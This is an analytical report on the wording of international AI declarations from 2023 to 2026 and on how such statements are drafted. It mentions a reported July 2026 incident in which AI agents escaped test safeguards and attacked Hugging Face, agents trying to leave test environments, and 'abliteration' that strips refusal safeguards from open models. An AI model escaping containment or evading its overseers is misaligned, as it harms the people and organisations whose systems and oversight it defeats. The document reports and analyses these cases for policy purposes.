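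The signatories agreed to very little about risk. The text uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk" or "safety". The closest passage is a short section on secure and trusted AI, in which they recognise the importance of security and of voluntary measures led by industry. They also recognise a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice that anyone may use. They take note of seven other initiatives, including a charter on spreading access to AI and a playbook on training workers.

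The strongest commitment that requires any new activity is that the signatories "will work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity, which a government could meet by giving a speech. The text also addresses a problem that Bletchley covered only briefly, that many countries cannot afford the computing power or connections they need to use AI. For their governments, a declaration on cheaper access may matter more than one on the dangers of models they cannot build. But the signatories only recognise the importance of access and take note of the charter, so poorer countries gained no firm promise either.

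The soft wording predates any last-minute bargaining. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft circulated to officials on 10 February, is almost identical to the final version and already contains the phrase "voluntary and non-binding". This draft was itself a revision, so negotiators may have weakened the text earlier.

### Évian, June 2026

The G7 leaders issued no separate statement on AI at their summit in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June 2026, but they included wording on it in two of the nine statements they adopted unanimously. The host, Emmanuel Macron, listed the nine in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic* (2026). Their subjects include Ebola, cancer and migrant smuggling.

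In one paragraph of the G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026), the leaders "ask" their finance ministers and central bank governors "to further discuss" the opportunities and potential risks of AI, including in finance. They also ask the G7's group of cyber experts to share more information, "as appropriate", and encourage cyber security agencies to talk more with other G7 bodies. They set no date and do not ask for a report. *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, a Reuters article in The Straits Times, said the leaders would task officials with assessing the effects of frontier models on financial stability and jobs. Unlike an assessment, the discussions requested in the statement need not produce anything the public can read.

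The G7 leaders were firmer about children. In their call on a safer digital space for minors, they addressed chatbots and sexual deepfakes and asked ministers to assess progress by the end of 2026. No other commitment in these texts has so firm a date. However, the ministers will be assessing their own work, which does not cover frontier risk.

In the version of the same call that Canada published, the leaders say "it is important for providers to" develop safety settings for children who use chatbots. Asianet Newsable's *G7, India Demand Overhaul of Digital World for Children's Safety* quoted a stronger version, in which "providers need to" do so. It is unclear why the two differ.

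On the last day, the G7 leaders had a lunch meeting, which drew much of the press attention, with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several smaller AI companies, including Cohere and Mistral. The theme was the "safe, rapid and effective deployment" of AI, according to WTOP News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026) counts it as only the second formal summit session between G7 leaders and business figures, after a 2011 meeting with internet executives. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led alliance to set rules for AI. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nothing binding came of the closed-door meeting.

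Leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected countries or companies outside the United States access to advanced American models. Washington had cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models days earlier. The growth statement does not mention the scheme.

Macron announced the most definite plan orally, telling reporters that the leaders had agreed to build a platform on which democracies would set common standards for AI and share what they learned about security threats. Ministers were to meet in September to finalise it. The plan has an actor, an act and a date, so by the five questions it is more definite than anything the leaders wrote about frontier models. But it depends on Macron's account of what the other leaders had accepted, and as host he had good reason to present the summit as a success.

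The leaders made no general promise to evaluate frontier models together, although *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) says that they unanimously agreed to share data and adopt impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models. The words it quotes come from the call on children's safety, where the leaders say only that research and policy "benefits from" these measures when studying the effects on minors.

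The digital ministers had come slightly closer to one in May, when they said they "will initiate discussions" with the OECD and members of an international network for AI measurement on making different methods of assessing AI risk easier to compare. The verb is strong and the subject is relevant, but they promised only to start those discussions during the French presidency, which runs to the end of 2026.

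### The strongest commitment in each text

For each text, the table lists the commitment that would probably have the largest effect if governments kept it. The selection is based on what governments promised to do, even where a text uses a stronger verb for something trivial.

| Text | Promise | Operative verb | Who must act | Deadline | Who checks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code of conduct, October 2023 | Proposals for tools to monitor how companies follow the code | "commit to develop" | G7 governments | None | Nobody named | G7 |
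| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | A research network on frontier AI safety | "resolve to support" | 28 governments and the EU | None | Nobody named | UK government |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | Cooperation between safety institutes on research | "strive to promote" | 10 governments and the EU | None | Nobody named | UK government |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Thresholds for severe risk | "plan to collaborate" | 27 governments and the EU, with companies and researchers | Proposals before the Paris summit of February 2025, as an "ambition" | Nobody named | AI Seoul Summit |
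| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Shared understanding of how AI could serve humanity | "will work to foster" | 87 governments, the EU and one UN fund | None | Nobody named | AI Impact Summit |
| Évian growth statement, June 2026 | Talks on the opportunities and risks of AI | "ask" | Finance ministers and central bank governors | None | Nobody named | G7 |
| Évian call on minors, June 2026 | Review of progress on children's safety online | "ask" | G7 ministers | End of 2026 | The ministers themselves | G7 |

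### What changed over the period

By 2026, governments had almost stopped mentioning loss of control over AI in these texts. They had hinted at it at Bletchley, the G7 had included self-replicating models in the Hiroshima code, and ministers had described it in some detail at Seoul. The New Delhi signatories and the G7 leaders at Évian left it out. The risk paragraph in the digital ministers' declaration of May 2026 covers design flaws, cyber attacks and chemical, biological and radiological misuse, but not systems that escape human direction. It also omits nuclear misuse, which the G7 had listed in 2023.

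Concerns about misuse stayed in the declarations longer. Governments raised cyber security at Bletchley, in the Hiroshima code and at Évian. They raised biological weapons in both years of safety summits, and digital ministers did so again in 2026. The leaders at Évian added possible effects on the financial system, and one whole text dealt with effects on children. Both of these subjects are closer to what voters and finance ministries already worry about.

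The turn towards adoption and growth was gradual. Even the Bletchley Declaration opens with AI's "enormous global opportunities". At Seoul, leaders treated innovation and inclusivity as goals alongside safety, and the organisers dropped "Safety" from the summit's name. The new emphasis was also plain in the G7 by 2025, when ministers were building on a leaders' statement called "AI for Prosperity" and working through an "AI Adoption Roadmap" (G7, 2025). The New Delhi declaration completed the shift in the summit series. It describes AI's benefits at length and never uses the word "risk".

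Some of this change reflects who hosted the summits and who attended. Britain called a summit about safety, while India wanted one about access and development. The G7 is a fairer comparison because its members stayed the same, and its statements changed less. In 2026 its digital ministers still endorsed the Hiroshima framework, so the seven governments had not withdrawn their earlier list of dangers, but they gave more of their new text to small businesses, energy and open-source models.

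Commitments became more specific from Bletchley to the ministers' meeting at Seoul, then less so at New Delhi. The Évian summit set a firm date on children's safety and made a vague request on frontier models. Digital commitments were a smaller share of the total at Évian than at the 2025 summit, where they accounted for 47%, but Bitter argues that Évian's substance made up for this. The written commitments on frontier AI don't support that argument, though Macron's platform might if governments built it.

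### Two explanations for vague wording

Vague wording may hide disagreement, as in the G7 digital ministers' declaration. CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026) reports that the United States objected to language on the environmental effects of AI, and ministers agreed to cover only energy consumption. The declaration does not use the words "climate" or "emissions". It refers instead to "negative externalities", an economist's term for costs that fall on other people. The copy held by the University of Toronto's G7 Information Centre has two stray closing brackets in the passage on energy. These are probably left over from the negotiations, since negotiators use square brackets to mark wording they have not settled.

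A vague text also lets each government describe it differently at home. The G7 ministers headed their section "Promoting Secure AI", but the UK government's notice, *G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* (2026), lists the subject as "AI safety". A minister in London can tell safety campaigners that the G7 has acted on their concern, while a minister in another country can tell business groups that it has not.

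The disagreement was bigger at Évian, and the leaders wrote even less about it. Just before the summit, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had said that sovereignty required "unhindered access to AI". The American government had just shown that it could withdraw that access overnight. The leaders' growth statement included nothing about access to models.

On the more generous view, vague wording lets rivals sign the same text. The Bletchley declaration is the best example, because the United States and China both signed its warning of catastrophic harm, a substantial statement for rivals to make together. The signatories also openly recognised that their approaches might vary with national circumstances and laws. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) called the declaration a "landmark agreement", a description it probably deserved as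 an agreement about the danger.

The presence of rivals explains the vagueness of the later texts less well, because small groups of close partners often wrote no more precisely than groups that included rivals. The eleven signatories of the Seoul Declaration included neither China nor Russia, but their text is vaguer than the one that ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed the next day, also without China. At Évian, seven allies met with no rival present and asked their finance ministers to hold talks.

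The New Delhi declaration only partly fits the generous view. The United States, China and Russia all signed it, but it contains no shared warning like the one that made Bletchley worthwhile. Governments that wanted to discuss loss of control with China or Russia gained a precedent for meeting, but no wording on the subject to start from.

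## What do the two calls of autumn 2026 commit their signatories to?

The Call for Control, which leaders signed in September 2026, commits them to almost nothing because it is a list of requests. The Paris Call, which governments and companies signed seven weeks later, contains promises. Outsiders could check some of these, such as the companies' pledge to build ways of shutting a model down. But the Paris Call sets no dates, and it often leaves each company or government to decide when a promise applies.

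### What prompted the Call for Control

The leaders justified the Call for Control by citing recent cases of AI systems bypassing test safeguards and entering real systems. They named no company, but InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) interprets the passage, almost certainly correctly, as a reference to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

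According to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), Norway's prime minister, Støre, said that he and Finland's president, Stubb, had acted on concerns raised by representatives of AI companies. Stubb told POLITICO that neither of them was a doomsayer. InfoCom reports that he was worried about biological weapons made with AI's help, cyber attacks by AI agents, and the lethal use of autonomous systems. Of these worries, only the cyber attacks appear in the text the leaders signed.

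The organisers decided not to ask for a pause or a slowdown. Støre came close in the launch announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), where he said that the most advanced models must develop at a pace that keeps them under control. The Call does not specify how fast that is or who should judge it. Leaving out a slowdown probably made the text easier to sign for governments that want AI investment.

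### What the leaders asked for

The leaders asked companies to develop open safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". It is unclear who would make the testing mandatory. A company can require its staff to test every model, but it can also drop that rule when a competitor is about to release one. Only a government can impose a test that a company is not free to skip. The leaders did not say that they would pass a law requiring such tests or ask other governments to, although most of them lead governments that could propose one.

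They also wanted qualified evaluators to have "sufficient access to assess risks". This could mean typing questions into a finished chatbot, or spending weeks with a version of the model whose safeguards the company has switched off, which would show much more about what the model can do. The leaders did not specify which, so companies could offer very different amounts of access and all claim to have met the request.

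Testing before release would not have prevented the July attack either. OpenAI's agents did the damage while the company was testing them, so stronger containment during tests would have been more useful. A good safety protocol might require this, but the leaders did not specifically ask for it.

The leaders asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also wanted countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. Such access would matter to many poorer countries, because a government that buys a model but has nobody able to test it must take the developer's word that it is safe. These are the only requests that apply to the signatories' own governments in their everyday work, but the leaders "call for" these steps instead of promising to take them, and they address governments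 that did not sign as much as those that did.

They asked members of the United Nations to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model's capabilities cross certain thresholds. This was less than the headlines suggested, since commissioning a study would count as exploring. Stubb used stronger language in the launch announcement, encouraging members to act so that bodies with these powers would exist.

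Stubb himself prefers a UN body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. But he told POLITICO that he had left the form open so that doubts about the UN would not stop the initiative. Støre also made the comparison with the IAEA. It is limited because inspectors can weigh uranium, but to check a model's capabilities they would need tests that every government accepts, and those do not exist yet.

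The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the Call on the day it launched. His post, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026), kept the word "explore". He also welcomed the first thematic brief from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The leaders had asked members to build on "existing international mechanisms" without naming any. The panel is an obvious candidate, although it provides evidence about AI rather than inspecting companies.

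### Who signed the Call for Control

The 22 leaders who backed the Call at its launch came from the European Commission and 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the Emirates. Finland's president and prime minister both signed.

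Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission, but only eight of the EU's 27 member states were on the list. France, Italy and Poland were among those missing.

The leaders invited others to join, but there is little sign that anyone has. A day later, Stanciuc gave a count of 21 countries, one more than the original list, but neither that article nor later reports name a new country. The count may include Finland twice, which would bring the original list to 21 without von der Leyen.

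### Would a global agreement take too long?

Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, welcomed the attempt to prevent harm but told the news agency AWP, in a report carried by cash.ch, that politicians were losing control of the companies rather than of the technology. He said a global agreement would take years to negotiate, and the companies could carry on as before in the meantime. He wanted the EU and the US government to enforce existing European legislation and laws against computer attacks, and to make developers liable. He thought prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions would soon end the companies' irresponsible behaviour.

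Spielkamp is right about the delay. The leaders called only for exploring an institution, and negotiations on its powers could start only after that. His alternative would be faster where a suitable law exists, but it might not be as simple as he suggests. Laws against hacking usually require intent, and prosecutors could struggle to show that a company intended its agents to escape from a test. Liability for careless testing would avoid that difficulty. The organisers do not seem to have answered him publicly.

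Others thought an international approach was necessary but doubted that a statement was enough. Nicolas Moës, who runs the non-profit The Future Society, said that no government could regulate frontier AI alone, but that governments would also have to spend diplomatic, political and financial capital, according to Finance.ua's *20 країн вимагають створити глобальний регулятор штучного інтелекту*, which relays an NBC News report. The signatories of the Call for Control pledged no money and scheduled no negotiations.

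### What the Paris signatories added

Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 people on 9 November, some at the Élysée and others by video. They included heads of government, researchers and the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, although the United States did not sign. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* noted that the list of participants included no official EU representative, despite the EU's role in writing AI rules.

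The first list of signatories, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, has six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All of them except France had signed the Call for Control. It also has ten companies and four civil society organisations, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero.

The Dutch government's later list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, which may have signed late. But the nine governments on that list are also exactly the ones whose leaders attended, counting France as host, so a Dutch official may have mistaken participants for signatories. Those three signatures are therefore less certain than the others. The Dutch list also omits one company, Sakana AI.

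The Paris signatories mixed promises with statements that something matters. The table separates them, using the wording published by the Dutch government.

| Subject | Wording | Who | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common framework for evaluating models | "are committed to establishing" | Policy makers, researchers and developers | No date |
| Results of evaluations | "agree to publish" | All signatories | Only "non-sensitive" findings |
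| Safety standards | "commit to ensure strict compliance" | All signatories | Only standards that national authorities have set or recognised |
| Capabilities, limitations and known risks | "commit to disclose" | Developers | No stated audience or level of detail |
| Outside evaluation | commit to "support" | Developers | Only "where appropriate" |
| Means of shutting models down | "commit to implement" | Developers | Only operations within their control |
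| Removal of safeguards | "acknowledge the risk" | Developers | No action promised |
| Responsibility for large-scale damage | "recognize the need" | Policy makers | No promise to legislate |
| Shared incident reporting | "recognize the value" | All signatories | No promise to set it up |
| Channels for whistleblowers | "commit to offer" | Policy makers | Only concerns about systemic risks, on "reasonable grounds" |

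### A common framework for evaluation

Governments, researchers and developers are to create one framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It would have common technical standards and methods and focus on dangerous misuse and loss of control. The promise is fairly definite, because people can check whether the framework exists. But the framework is to build on existing ones, so the signatories could collect what they already have and give it a new name.

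Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, called for closer technical exchanges on evaluation. She also stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, Libnanews (2026) reported. A framework can allow for different approaches if governments agree on the tests and differ on what to do with the results, but it would be harder to sustain if each government also chose its own tests.

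The signatories also agreed to publish their findings in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. Suppose two institutes test the same model's ability to find software flaws, one giving it ten attempts at each task and the other only one. The first institute will probably report a higher success rate, and a reader who sees only the two percentages may think the model has changed. A standard format could require both institutes to state the number of attempts.

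The signatories limited this promise to "non-sensitive findings". Some limit is necessary, since publishing a detailed report on how a model helped to make a pathogen would be dangerous. But they did not say who decides what is sensitive, and a company could call a result sensitive merely because it is embarrassing. They also left the repository's contents uncertain, writing only that it "could encompass" testing tools, risk assessments and the results of stress tests.

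### What the developers promised

Developers committed to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color reported this as a promise to inform the public. The signatories did not specify an audience, so a company might argue that a confidential report to a regulator was enough. The commitment also covers only known risks, and a company that tests less will know of fewer.

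The developers qualified their promise on outside evaluation more heavily than any other. They will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Proportionality is a sensible test, because a small update to a weak model does not need weeks of outside study. The reference to existing practices is more of a problem, because a company that lets evaluators in for a few days before a release could keep doing so and say that it had honoured the Paris Call. A company that allows no outside evaluation could say that this was its existing practice.

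Macron's summary was stronger than the text. In a post on X, reproduced in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), he wrote that everyone had made commitments on three priorities, including independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models. BetaKit was closer to the text in reporting that the companies would permit "some" independent testing.

The promise on shutdown is firmer. Developers will build fail-safe mechanisms to stop model operations, "including during training and internal use". Those words make this the Paris commitment most relevant to the July attack, which happened before any release. The promise covers only operations "within their control", a limit that is hard to avoid because once a company has published a model's weights, it cannot switch off the copies that other people run on their own computers.

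The developers promised to have a way of stopping a model but did not say when they would use it. A company could keep that promise by building an excellent shutdown system, yet leave it unused while an agent did serious harm.

The companies were more cautious about open models. They "acknowledge the risk" of people removing a model's safeguards, including by "abliteration", which is editing the weights so the model no longer refuses dangerous requests. In the same sentence, they insist on preserving the benefits of open-weight development. Mistral AI and Hugging Face, whose businesses depend partly on open models, both signed, which may explain why the companies agreed on the problem but not on a remedy.

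Developers also recognised the importance of continuous risk management, real-time monitoring and reporting lines that protect their own researchers. They are "committed to working on" company structures with clear responsibilities, adequate resources and independent oversight, but they could keep that commitment for years without changing their structures.

Governments promised little in return on liability. In the text, policy makers only "recognize the need" for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, although ABC Color wrote that they had committed to clarifying this. The policy makers give two reasons for such laws, protecting the people harmed and giving companies legal certainty, and these can conflict. With a cap on damages, for example, a company would know the most it could lose, but some victims might not be fully compensated.

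### What "strict compliance" adds

The strictest language in the Paris Call concerns safety standards. All signatories commit to "strict compliance" with rigorous standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. How much this requires depends entirely on the standards those authorities have already adopted.

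Norway can illustrate the clause with and without such standards. It is outside the EU, but the EU's AI Act is set to become Norwegian law, according to *EU AI collaboration under the spotlight in Norway*, a page from Havtil, the country's offshore safety regulator. The Act puts strict requirements on AI in sectors such as health and education, including risk assessment, transparency and human control. A company that signed the Paris Call and supplies a high-risk system to Norwegian hospitals after the Act takes effect would have to meet these requirements even if it had not signed. If it fails, the authorities will act under the law. Critics could also quote the company's promise, and perhaps use it to argue for independent evaluation where the law lets the company check its own work.

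If the company supplies the same system before the Act takes effect, and no Norwegian authority has set or recognised another standard for it, the company has no standard to comply with and can keep its promise without changing anything. The government can keep its promise just as easily, because this clause does not oblige anyone to write a standard.

The signature would add most where an authority has "recognized" a standard without making it law. For example, a national authority might endorse a voluntary test of whether a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon. No court could order OpenAI to run the test, but the company has promised strict compliance with recognised standards, so it would struggle to justify refusing. The proposed international standards that Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish could one day be such a case. A government would first have to recognise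 them, and the institute may not count as a competent authority, since it is not a regulator.

The signatories also did not say which country's authority counts. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, and the United States did not sign. The two companies could read the clause as referring to the countries where they sell their models or only to the country where they develop them. The word "national" is also a problem in the EU, because the AI Act gives the European Commission, not national authorities, the power to supervise the makers of general-purpose models. A literal reading suggests that the clause leaves out the AI Act's rules for these models, the most developed rules available to the signatories, though they are very unlikely to have intended this.

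### Incidents, early warning and whistleblowers

Governments, researchers and developers say they "are committed to" information sharing, reporting and early warning systems, but the wording that follows is much weaker. They call rapid alert systems "essential" without promising to build one, and they "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents.

Agreement on classification would be useful because nobody can tell how often agents escape from tests if one company records an escape as a configuration error and another records a similar one as a loss of control. The signatories also want to share early signs of serious harm. An agent that tries and fails to get out of its test environment has caused no damage, but other developers running similar tests would want to know about the attempt. A company may still be reluctant to tell competitors or regulators about an event that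 nobody outside the company noticed. The signatories do not say how soon a company should report such an event or what happens if it does not.

The signatories are just as hesitant about a new international mechanism for cooperation. They recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", which leaves them free to conclude that it would not.

The governments' firmest promise is to whistleblowers. Policy makers "commit to offer" secure and confidential channels through which employees and others can report systemic risks without fear of legal or professional retaliation. A journalist could check whether the channels exist by asking each government for the address. Protecting the people who use them is harder and may require changes to employment law. A Dutch channel could receive a report from an engineer in San Francisco, but the Dutch government could do little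 if her American employer then fired her.

### No shared limits on risk

The day after the Paris meeting, Stanciuc reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, thought the declaration was too weak, and noted that it set no shared risk limits. Such a limit would bar every developer from certain actions, whatever its competitors were doing. Companies might agree, for example, not to release any model that gives an amateur substantial help with a biological weapon. Without a shared limit, two companies could get the same alarming result from the same test, make opposite decisions, and both comply with the Paris Call.

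The Paris signatories agreed on how to compare test results but not on which result should stop a release. This is a serious and long-standing gap. Two and a half years earlier, at Seoul in 2024, ministers planned to develop proposals on thresholds for severe risk, and companies agreed to set thresholds of their own. Governments probably need common tests before they can agree on a limit, so starting with tests is reasonable, but the signatories did not say that limits would come next.

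The Élysée presents the text as the first declaration to bring together commitments from AI companies in support of a coordinated international response to the risks of advanced models, ABC Color reported. That is only partly true, because companies had already made safety commitments at Seoul, which the Paris signatories cite. The new element is that companies and governments signed the same text on frontier AI. They now have one list of promises to discuss at later meetings, but this does not answer CeSIA's objection, because the text still sets no limit.

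The Élysée's announcement also gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews, and BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. Google and Meta did not sign, so even full compliance would leave out two of the largest developers.

### What has happened since

The three extra governments on the Dutch list are the only reported additions to the Paris Call, and their status is doubtful. The shared repository and the rapid alert system do not appear to have started. This is not surprising only weeks after the signing, but without deadlines there is no date after which the signatories would be late.

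Urke (2026) reported in *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* on 12 October that Norway's government was preparing a new AI safety strategy. The strategy could turn parts of the two calls into policy, although Norway might have written one without them.

Britain has been the most active in following up. In September, Støre asked for a bigger role for the G7 and for Britain's coming presidency of the G20. He told POLITICO that the UN had a wide field of action, while the two smaller groups could be more focused. At the Paris meeting, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute and said he would put AI at the forefront of the G20's discussions in 2027. Libnanews reported that his government wants to advance international standards while promoting uses of AI such as research on cancer and dementia. Three weeks later, he proposed the Manchester Compact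 for G20 members to sign.

Burnham's plan could bring in the United States and China, which Stubb has said he wants to attract. It may also weaken the promises, since a text on outside evaluation or shutdown would need the agreement of governments that have so far accepted neither.

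## How is a joint statement drafted?

Officials usually write most of a joint statement before its signatories meet. Governments rarely publish drafts or minutes, so outsiders know the usual steps mainly from general diplomatic practice. For statements on AI, the public evidence consists of a few leaders' remarks, an occasional draft, and small differences between the versions that governments post.

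Officials can settle nearly all of a joint statement's wording before a summit begins, as they must have done for the Bletchley Declaration. Fortune (2023) was already discussing the declaration on 1 November, the first of the summit's two days, and twenty-eight governments could hardly have negotiated it that morning. People who came to the summit to discuss AI risk therefore had little chance to change it. Fortune cited a report that several Chinese academics at the summit had signed a statement asking for stricter measures than the declaration contained, but added that this was not China's official position.

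India's summit in February 2026 followed the same pattern, since the draft circulated beforehand was almost the same as the final declaration.

### From first draft to publication

The penholder is the government or agency that writes the draft and handles everyone else's changes. At a summit, this is normally the host. The penholder has an advantage because any sentence that nobody objects to stays in, and other governments have to argue for each change they want.

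The penholder sends the draft to officials in the other governments, who consult their ministries. A sentence about testing AI models before release might go to the technology ministry, which would have to arrange the tests, and to the trade ministry, which may worry about scaring off investors. Lawyers check whether any verb implies a legal obligation. Each government then sends back a single position, even if its ministries disagreed.

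Negotiators put disputed words in square brackets. For example, if a draft reads "Developers will allow independent testing", one government might prefer "should" and another might want to add "where appropriate". The penholder would then circulate the sentence as "Developers [will] [should] allow independent testing [where appropriate]", so that everyone can see what remains open. Officials might agree to keep "will" in return for adding "where appropriate". Such trades may explain why strong verbs and weakening phrases so often occur in the same sentence, although we can't confirm this from the final text alone. The stray brackets in the G7 digital ministers' declaration of May 2026 are one of the few visible signs of this stage.

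When few disputes remain, the penholder may use a silence procedure. Officials receive a final text and a deadline, and the text is adopted if nobody objects in time. This saves a meeting and makes objecting more awkward, since a government has to do it in its own name. The procedure is also risky for a small country with one official working on AI, who may be ill or travelling when the deadline passes. NATO and the EU use it regularly, but there seems to be no public account of its use for an AI statement.

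Leaders or ministers then approve the text, and each government publishes it, often with its own press release and translation. Differences can reappear at this stage. Norway and Finland closely coordinated the launch of the Call for Control, and the Norwegian broadcaster NRK published a story based on the prime minister's press release about five minutes before the Call appeared on the Finnish president's website. But the two offices quoted the Finnish president, Stubb, differently. In the release from the President of the Republic of Finland, he says that people can compete, cooperate or withdraw. *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026) quotes the Norwegian version, in which the last option is to slow development down. Stubb prefers cooperation in both, but the Norwegian version mentions a slowdown, which the organisers had kept out of the Call.

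News agencies can alter the meaning further. In the English text of the Call, the proposed institution would convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed", presumably by AI models. According to a summary by the Norwegian agency NTB, which NRK published, the institution would call in states that cross the limits. A Norwegian who read only the summary could think the leaders wanted a body to discipline governments.

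### Consensus in the G7

Each G7 leader has a personal representative called a sherpa, after the guides who help climbers reach a summit. The sherpas meet several times in the months before the leaders do. They and their staff negotiate the statements and refer only unresolved disputes to the leaders. Officials from the relevant ministries do the same work for ministers' declarations.

A text in the G7's name needs the agreement of all seven members, so any of them can block a word. In May 2026, for example, the United States objected to language on AI's environmental effects, so the digital ministers settled for a passage on energy consumption. The government that wants least therefore has the most influence over a disputed sentence, but the other six can refuse a weak version and drop the subject, or tell journalists who was responsible. The benefit of these compromises is that everyone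 knows all seven governments accepted the result, including the one that was hardest to persuade.

Outsiders can see little of this process. The AI session at Évian took place behind closed doors, so Constantin had to rely largely on the proposals company executives made there to report on it. The leaders' written statements do not show who proposed or removed a sentence, so readers cannot tell whether a member gave up a strong clause on testing or never wanted one.

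A host can avoid some of these difficulties by publishing a summary in its own name. Britain did this at Bletchley, where it issued a chair's summary as well as the declaration. The chair does not need everyone to approve each word, but still has reason to be accurate because participants can contradict the summary in public. However, the summary does not commit the other participants.

Hosts of larger summits also look for consensus, but they can publish a statement without the governments that refuse it. France did so in February 2025, when the United States and Britain declined to sign. Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration* noted that The Guardian had seen a draft. A leaked draft can show the terms proposed before governments made their final decisions. Readers can compare it with the published text to see what changed, but it seldom shows who asked for the change.

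### Open calls

In an open call, the initiators decide the text and invite others to accept it or stay out. A government that objects to a word cannot block the text, but it may persuade the initiators to change the wording before the launch. Governments that join afterwards normally accept the text as it stands.

The Call for Control followed this route. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026), published in The Wall Street Journal, reports that Støre texted Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, while the organisers were recruiting signatories. By Støre's account, Carney replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in."

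Nobody can consult several ministries in ten minutes, so Canadian officials may already have studied a draft, or Carney may have agreed to the idea and left them to check the wording later. The second would reverse the usual order and make it hard for officials to object, since their prime minister would already have said yes. It is unclear from the public accounts which happened, or whether any of the first signatories asked for changes. The copy on the Norwegian government's website has a file name ending in "final", which suggests that there were earlier drafts, but the organisers do not appear to have released any.

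Reluctant governments can decline to join a statement, so its initiators have to guess their objections in advance. The best-documented case is the proposed international institution. Stubb wanted it inside the UN but left that question open so that doubts about the UN would not block the proposal. DCNews and enikos.gr's *AI*, which both relay his interview with POLITICO, took this as a reference to President Trump's scepticism about the UN.

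The sentence that the President of Finland published fits this aim closely. The leaders address "UN member states", which include almost every government, but do not say that the institution must belong to the UN. They reassure governments that are tired of new bodies by asking members to build on "existing international mechanisms". They agreed on what the institution should be able to do and left its form for later.

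This made room for more than one plan. Carney, for instance, has proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and limits, according to Zeff and colleagues. He and Stubb could both sign without giving up their own ideas. But readers, and perhaps some signatories, will fill in the missing details differently. Hindustan Times described the proposal as an institution "under the UN framework", which is Stubb's preference but not what the leaders wrote. If negotiations begin, the signatories may discover that they had different institutions in mind.

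An open call is attractive when the most important governments are unlikely to agree, because the others do not have to wait for them. NRK asked Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what an appeal changes. He conceded that the question was fair, but said governments had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political means available, because a few companies in a few countries were doing the leading research. His answer gives a reason to try an appeal but does not show that appeals work.

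### Clearance of agency guidance

Security agencies need less political agreement for co-sealed guidance. One agency drafts it, its partners comment, and each partner decides whether to add its logo. The agencies do not normally publish the drafts or comments, so the details are partly inferred, but their announcements support this outline. For example, the Canadian centre said it had "joined" the Australian centre in the May 2026 guidance on AI agents.

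An agency can stay out of joint guidance without stopping the others from publishing it. The data security guidance of May 2025, for instance, came out without a Canadian agency. Canadian officials may have disagreed with it, but they may also have been short of staff or preparing similar advice of their own. A G7 statement could not go ahead without Canada.

The subject also makes agreement easier. If two agencies disagree about how often an organisation should check its data, they can recommend a minimum and let readers do more. Two governments that disagree about whether AI could escape human control have no such simple compromise. Agency guidance usually makes no promises on a government's behalf, so fewer ministries are likely to insist on seeing it, though lawyers and senior officials probably still check a sensitive document. The 2023 guidelines on secure AI development involved 23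 agencies, so a small core must have done most of the writing, and many of the others probably did little beyond approving it.

The Five Eyes warning of June 2026 was closer to a diplomatic statement. Six agency heads signed it, and each presumably had to be comfortable defending its forecast of months, not years. It is not known who wrote that forecast or whether anyone tried to soften it. Each agency could still choose how to present the warning at home, and the Australians left the forecast out of their summary.

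### Comparing versions of the Paris Call

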